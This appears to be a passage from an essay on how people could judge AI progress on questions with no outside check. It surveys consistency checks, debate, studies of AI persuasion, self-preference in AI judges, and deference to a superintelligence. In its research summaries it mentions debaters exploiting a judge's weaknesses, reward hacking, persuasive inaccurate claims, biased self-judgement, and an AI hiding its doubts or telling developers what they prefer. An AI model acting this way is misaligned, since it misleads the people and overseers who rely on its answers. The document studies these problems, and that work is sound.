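The main objection to using teachability as a test is that it misses progress people can't learn. Schut and colleagues removed concepts that a weaker program couldn't pick up, and some of AlphaZero's most powerful ideas may have been among them. A new version of a chess program might improve through thousands of tiny adjustments that no person could remember. It would win more games, but grandmasters who studied it might not play any better. It would be wrong to conclude that the program had made no progress, just as Nagel's nine-year-olds would be wrong to conclude that physicists had learned nothing because the physicists couldn't teach them Maxwell's equations.

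Failing a teachability test is much weaker evidence than passing one, because people can fail to learn something for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as bad teaching or too little time. A proof can also become easier after people have worked on it, as Sawin's simpler argument for the unit distance result shows. A mathematician who can't follow one of the 722 manuscripts today may be able to learn the same idea from a textbook in ten years.

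A defender of the test can reply that whether something counts as progress depends on whom the progress is for. On Dellsén's for-whom view, progress consists in what newly public information enables people to understand. If nobody can learn a machine's chess concept, the concept may improve the machine's play without improving people's understanding of chess. The test therefore correctly excludes the concept, which hasn't yet become progress in human understanding.

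This reply works only if the question is about human understanding. A chess player choosing a program for analysis can compare the programs' results against each other, and a programmer who needs a certain theorem can rely on Lean. Neither has to understand the moves or the proof. A teacher who wants to know whether people have learned from a machine should test them without it.

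## Questions with no outside check

Some questions can't be settled by an observation, such as an eclipse, or by a formal proof that Lean can check. One example is the dispute between Bird and Dellsén about what scientific progress consists in. Philosophers have tested both accounts against imaginary cases, but no measurement could show that either is right. Many ethical questions are similar, such as how much people should care about those who will live in a thousand years. So are many questions in *conceptual research*, where researchers look for the right way to think about a problem before anyone can test an answer.

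If a machine proposed a new theory on a question with no outside check, people would need another way to evaluate it. They could look for contradictions in the machine's answers, have another machine argue against the theory, see whether the theory convinces people, or ask other AI models to judge it.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge who doesn't know the answers to several questions may still know how those answers must fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test machines whose individual decisions people can't mark as right or wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. The team can't win without getting past the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, though the judge can't tell which.

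Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how badly a model's probabilities conflict by calculating how much a bettor could win from them without any risk. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share price would fall slightly, 0.3833 that it would rise slightly or stay level, and 0.8167 that it would do one or the other. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bettor could trade tickets that pay $1 at those prices:

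| Ticket | Trade | Money received now |
|---|---|---|
| Slight fall | Buy | −$0.4000 |
| Slight rise or no change | Buy | −$0.3833 |
| Either of these | Sell | +$0.8167 |
| Total | | +$0.0334 |

If either event happens, the bettor collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If neither happens, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps about three cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct one exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability.

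Fluri and colleagues found contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a chess position does not change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Yet doing so sometimes changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Large errors were rare. The program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 such positions.

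The language models tested on forecasting questions did much worse. The table gives the share of tests with a serious contradiction, defined as one scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the answers should satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
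| A sports record never gets worse over time, and similar rules | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Those models are old, and newer ones do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of its models on two of these checks. But Andrews and Sarkar still found contradictions across 15 models, which became worse when the questions had more logical connections or when they added a news headline about the company.

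### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is a fairly good indicator of accuracy in forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that models with fewer contradictions had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their models.

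Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. It did better on the checks they had used to correct it, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that a simple correction can make a good forecast worse while improving a bad one. For example, suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.2, when the evidence supports 0.6 and 0.4. Adding 0.1 to each makes them consistent but makes the forecast for rain worse.

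A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar's example is someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor could construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against this person, who would still lose a lot of money. *Probability Contracts* (2026) therefore uses problems with known exact probabilities to measure the error that agreeing answers share. Nobody can measure that error in ethics, where there is no list of correct answers.

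Checking for contradictions can't show which of two consistent moral views is right. One machine might hold that only total happiness matters, and accept that a surgeon should therefore kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Another might hold that killing is always wrong, even to save a million people. The check is still useful when a machine condemns an act described in one way and approves of the same act described in another, because people then know not to rely on both verdicts. A new version that no longer does this has improved in one respect, though it may have dropped the better verdict.

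### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped each system would point out mistakes that the judge couldn't find alone. Suppose the two systems give different totals for 1,024 receipts. The judge asks both for the total of each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge can read.

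*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, because they could quote the relevant parts. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting judges answer on their own.

Their own experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate, so guessing would have been right half the time. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions.

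| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People were more accurate after a debate, and the improvement was statistically significant, but individual judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant by their own test.

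AI judges benefited less reliably from discussion. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Each judge's score was the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no clear difference in the other two.

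A critic helped the judge when the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings of critic and judge. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Developers can also use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that this makes models less likely to score well without doing what the scores are meant to reward. They also mention an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

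All these accuracy figures depend on questions with known answers. In ethics, the method that led to a single receipt might instead lead to the claim that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which the judge could assess only by intuition. Nobody could measure whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising moral mistakes, either. Debate can still expose errors in a philosophical argument that a judge can check, such as a false factual claim or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

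### When people agree with the machine

People often accept a philosophical argument because they find it convincing after thinking it over. Finding it convincing is weaker evidence of progress if the machine making the argument is generally very good at persuading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. AI changed their ratings by about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did, and elite debaters, including four world champions, changed them by 8.3 points more. After these debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, their effect was 9.7 points,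 which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising real money. People talked with an AI or a fundraiser about Save the Children, then could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote almost 300 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that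 their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

This makes the fact that a machine convinced someone much weaker evidence that it is right. Suppose a machine convinces 60% of its listeners when it is right and 10% when it is wrong. Knowing that it convinced a listener then multiplies the odds that it is right by 6. If it convinces 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, the odds increase by a factor of only 1.2, so a view with a 50% chance of being right goes up to about 55%. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't measure the ratio between these two rates, because whether a government should adopt a policy has no known answer. But their results about inaccurate claims suggest that the ratio could be close to 1.

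Judges could test this by having the machine defend the opposite view to a different group. If it convinces about as many people, its success is little evidence for either view. They could also wait to see whether people stay convinced. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a view that fades may still be true.

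Agreement among many people who have all talked to the same machine doesn't solve the problem, because they are like the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

### AI models as judges

People could instead ask AI models to judge, since a model can read many more arguments than a person can. But *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes evidence that models often favour their own answers over those from people or other models, partly because they can recognise their own writing. This bias varies a lot. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings. On one collection of questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did.

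Removing the names doesn't reliably help. *UDA* reports that large models tend to favour their own answers when the answers are anonymous. When real names appear, large models do this less and small models do it more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines how labels can bias a verdict in either direction. Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews findings that models favour others from the same family, and even models that behave similarly.

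A model that rates its own answers highly may be right about them. Suppose a new model prefers its own solutions to human ones 80% of the time. Researchers can check whether its solutions are better that often if the questions are about mathematics. In ethics, the same result could mean that the model is biased, better at ethics than people, or both. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference on open-ended tasks and notes that another large study focused on tasks with checkable answers. Open-ended tasks are closer to philosophy, but researchers need some other standard of quality for them, and other judges may also be biased.

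### Deferring to a superintelligence

A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. He called this the *principle of epistemic deference*.

The reasoning is sound if the machine really is more reliable. Suppose a machine is right about 90% of some kind of yes-or-no question and a person is right about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either the machine is right and the person wrong, or the reverse. The probability that the machine is right is

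(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The person should therefore defer. But if the machine is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.39, and the person would do better not to defer.

To apply Bostrom's principle, people must first establish that the machine is better than they are in the field concerned. The research group Forethought raised this problem in an interview about handing important questions over to AI, asking whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy when its philosophy went beyond our own competence. The principle doesn't solve this problem. A superintelligence is better than people at philosophy more or less by definition, but people would still need evidence that a particular machine was superintelligent.

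People judging a machine's progress would also need to know that it was telling them what it believed. A machine could have excellent beliefs about ethics and still give the answers its developers or users preferred.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A machine's record on questions people can check might still be evidence of its reliability on questions they can't, just as the telescope's accuracy in showing ships was a reason to trust what it showed of the stars. Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision-making, defends a similar idea for AI in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). He responds to the argument that AI is improving only at tasks that are easy to verify, such as coding and mathematics, by pointing out that AI systems have also become better at aspects of coding that are harder to verify, such as writing simple, elegant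 programs that other people can maintain.

This is some evidence that skill spreads to tasks that developers can't score automatically. But a programmer who maintains a badly written program will discover its faults within months, while someone who acts on a mistaken theory of ethics may never discover the mistake.

How much a good record shows also depends on which abilities a question needs. Take this argument:

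1. Factory farming causes chickens great suffering in order to make food cheaper.
2. It is wrong to cause animals great suffering in order to make food cheaper.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to farm chickens this way.

A machine with a good record in biology deserves some trust on the first claim. If it also has a good record of checking proofs, it deserves trust when it says the conclusion follows. Neither record is much evidence that it is right about the second claim, and many people who disagree about factory farming disagree about that claim.

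Researchers could partly test philosophical judgement on questions that philosophers once argued about and scientists later answered. Kant, for example, thought that physics had to use Euclid's geometry. Researchers could train a model only on text from before Einstein and see how well it judged the arguments for and against Kant's view. Success on many such questions would be better evidence of philosophical ability than success at chess. But the questions that scientists have answered may be unlike the ones that remain, and few moral questions have become measurable.

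Gooen suggests other tests, including whether an AI can predict what particular experts would say after careful thought. Those predictions can be checked, but they measure how well the AI understands the experts, who may be wrong.

### Wei Dai's worry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks philosophy may be among the hardest things to automate. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, is about whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

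Dai argues that people understand how science and mathematics work much better than how philosophy works. Mathematicians have written down axioms from which they can derive most of mathematics. Science has *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical recipe that gives higher initial probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express, then adjusts those probabilities to fit the data. Neither is a complete account, but Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. He therefore wants more work on *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people make progress on them.

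He worries about an AI that sincerely tries to do what its user wants but has to make important decisions very quickly. It might have to decide how to bargain with other AI systems, or whether some of them can suffer. Its user may be bad at such questions, and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after thinking about them for years. A philosophical mistake could do enormous harm before anyone noticed.

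Training could make such mistakes harder to notice. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that training an AI to be confident in human values may suppress philosophical doubts about them, or teach it to hide those doubts. If so, an AI's agreement with people about ethics might show only that its training had worked.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives more reason for optimism. He thinks that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. If he is right, the abilities that make AI good at mathematics and physics should also help it with philosophy. Physicists also made progress for centuries without Solomonoff induction, so people may not need an explicit theory of a method to use it well. But physicists had experiments to correct them, which philosophers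 mostly lack.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers generally can't be verified but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that human-level and superhuman AI systems would be capable of philosophical reasoning.

Gooen is the most optimistic, although he writes mainly about strategy and policy. He thinks developers could build capable "AI intellectuals" with existing technology, and that these could plausibly become about twice as effective as the best human intellectuals and safer to take advice from. He points out that people's judgement on speculative questions is also hard to verify. He recommends starting with a system only somewhat better than people and using its advice to decide what to build next.

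Going slowly gives people more time to find mistakes, but they still need some way to tell whether each new system is better than the last. They can compare scores for forecasts, but for ethics they would have to rely on the same imperfect signs as before. Someone who takes advice from a human philosopher has this problem too, but a mistaken AI model with hundreds of millions of users advises far more people than a philosopher does.
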